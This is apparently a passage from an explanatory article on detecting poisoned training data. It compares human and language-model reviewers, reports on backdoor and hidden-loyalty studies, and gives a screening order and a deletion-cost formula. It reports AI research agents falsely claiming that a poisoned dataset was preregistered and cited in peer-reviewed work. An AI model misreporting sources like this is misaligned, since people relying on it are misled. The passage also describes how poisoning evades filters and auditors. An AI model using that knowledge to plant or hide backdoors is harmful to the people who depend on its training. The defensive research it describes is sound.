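In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 students looked for the least natural text. Their accuracy was up to 97% when the trigger was a sentence that didn't fit its surroundings, but fell to 44% after the researchers rewrote that sentence to match the context. Accuracy was below 20% when the trigger was the topic of the text.

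These experiments don't measure how well people would spot poisoned data when shown a whole cluster. A sentence that looks natural once may look suspicious when it appears in 40 of 50 samples, and an average image combines evidence from thousands of pictures. But the clustering first has to separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones, and if the poisoned images are correctly labelled, a reviewer who can't see the trigger has almost no other evidence of poisoning.

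### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read far more samples than a person, but recent results are mixed. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) used Claude Haiku in place of a human auditor to check a 1% sample of transcripts from a model's training, in which the attack showed up as unauthorised tool calls. With the best prompt, Haiku flagged 22 transcripts, only one of which contained such a call. The researchers expect that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would find them, but a defender usually doesn't know what to look for.

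Claude Haiku 4.5 did better in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), where it rated samples of poisoned chat data by how concerning they were. The table shows the samples with the highest rating.

| Poisoned share of the data | Samples with the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even in the last row, a top-rated sample was about ten times as likely to be poisoned as a random one. But the counts are tiny, and they don't show how many of the poisoned samples received a lower rating.

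False alarms also limit what a model can do alone. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model acting as a security auditor flagged 242 messages, about 4% of a collection of Enron emails, for text that might deceive a language model. The emails were not intentionally malicious. If 0.25% of a dataset is poisoned, and an auditor flags all the poison along with 4% of the clean samples, only about 6% of the flagged samples will be poisoned.

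*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested language-model judges with and without a full description of the attack, and concluded that poisoning can survive defences that filter the data.

Models can be unreliable about the origin of data too. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI agents doing research very rarely noticed that a dataset was poisoned. One agent wrongly stated that the researchers behind the dataset had registered their study in advance, and another that a peer-reviewed publication cited the dataset. A defender who asks a model whether a source is trustworthy should therefore check its answer against the records.

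### Expert data and large datasets

Labeling even the few samples per cluster that LABOR needs may require a specialist, because far fewer people can tell whether a lung scan shows COVID-19 than can tell a stop sign from a speed-limit sign. Other data has no natural picture. Luo and colleagues also tested LABOR on network traffic records with 79 measurements each, and a person can't name a cluster of those by looking at a mosaic.

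The number of clusters can also be a problem. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) reports more than 1,000 clusters in some experiments. At 15 samples per cluster, an analyst would have to examine more than 15,000 records. The researchers therefore looked for a more efficient method, which compares how well models trained on other data fit each cluster.

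Reviewers also get tired and disagree with each other. Luo and colleagues point out that if someone notices a few mislabelled samples, the attacker can pass them off as ordinary noise. If two people judged the same samples independently, without knowing which cluster each came from, their disagreements would show how much the result depends on the reviewer. Mixing in samples from the unsuspected cluster would also show how often a reviewer mistakes clean samples for poisoned ones.

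### An order of work

The cheapest tests should come first, so that the expensive ones have less to examine:

1. Check the class sizes and the source records for anything unexpected.
2. Run the size, distance and cohesiveness rules on every class.
3. Retrain a network without the suspect clusters and check how it classifies them.
4. Inspect a random sample from each cluster that still looks suspicious, next to a sample from the rest of its class.
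5. Remove, relabel or keep the cluster, then retrain and test any trigger found.

In the second step, the defender must decide how to combine the rules. *Automatically determining poisonous attacks on neural networks* (Baracaldo Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2023), IBM's US patent 11,645,515, covers a system that runs a set of analyses on the clusters and combines the results into one decision. The abstract doesn't give a formula.

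The right way to combine the rules depends on what happens to a class after it is flagged. Suppose each of three rules has an 80% chance of flagging a poisoned class and a 5% chance of flagging a clean one, and their errors are independent. Flagging a class when at least one rule flags it catches 99.2% of poisoned classes and 14.3% of clean ones. Requiring all three to agree catches only 51.2% of poisoned classes, but almost no clean ones. Requiring one flag therefore suits a process that ends with inspection, while requiring all three suits automatic deletion. In practice, real subgroups in the data make the errors less independent than this example assumes.

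If one of 1,000 classes is poisoned, the first option would flag about 143 clean classes. If the smaller cluster in each flagged class holds 40% of the class on average, leaving out all of these clusters removes only about 6% of the data, so one retrained network is enough to test them all together. If retraining clears 95% of the clean clusters, about seven remain, plus the poisoned one. A reviewer who checks 29 samples from each has to look at roughly 230 images. But many of the remaining clusters will be real subgroups, which are the hardest to judge.

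A screening rule with many false alarms can leave the reviewer with too many samples to check. In *SCR* (2026), a new detector wrongly flagged 0.30% of the clean samples under the Adap-Blend attack, while Yuan and colleagues' gradient method flagged 33.43%. In a set of 50,000 clean images, those rates would give the reviewer 150 images to check with the new detector and about 16,700 with the gradient method. The new detector also flagged no samples in clean versions of three datasets.

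After inspection, the defender may still be unsure. Let P be the probability that the cluster is poisoned, D the cost of deleting it if it is clean, and K the cost of keeping it if it is poisoned. Deleting has the lower expected cost when

P > D / (D + K).

If keeping the poison (K) would be 20 times as harmful as losing the clean samples (D), the defender should delete the cluster when P exceeds about 5%. That ratio may be right for near-duplicate traffic signs. But D is much larger if the cluster might contain the only examples of a group that the network already classifies badly. If K is only twice D, the threshold rises to 33%.

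Instead of deleting a cluster, the defender can relabel it, as *Automatically determining whether an activation cluster contains poisonous data* proposes. Relabelling is much less risky once a person has seen that the images labelled as speed limit signs show stop signs. If the labels are already correct, the defender can collect more images of other classes that carry the same mark, or set the cluster aside until someone has traced where it came from.
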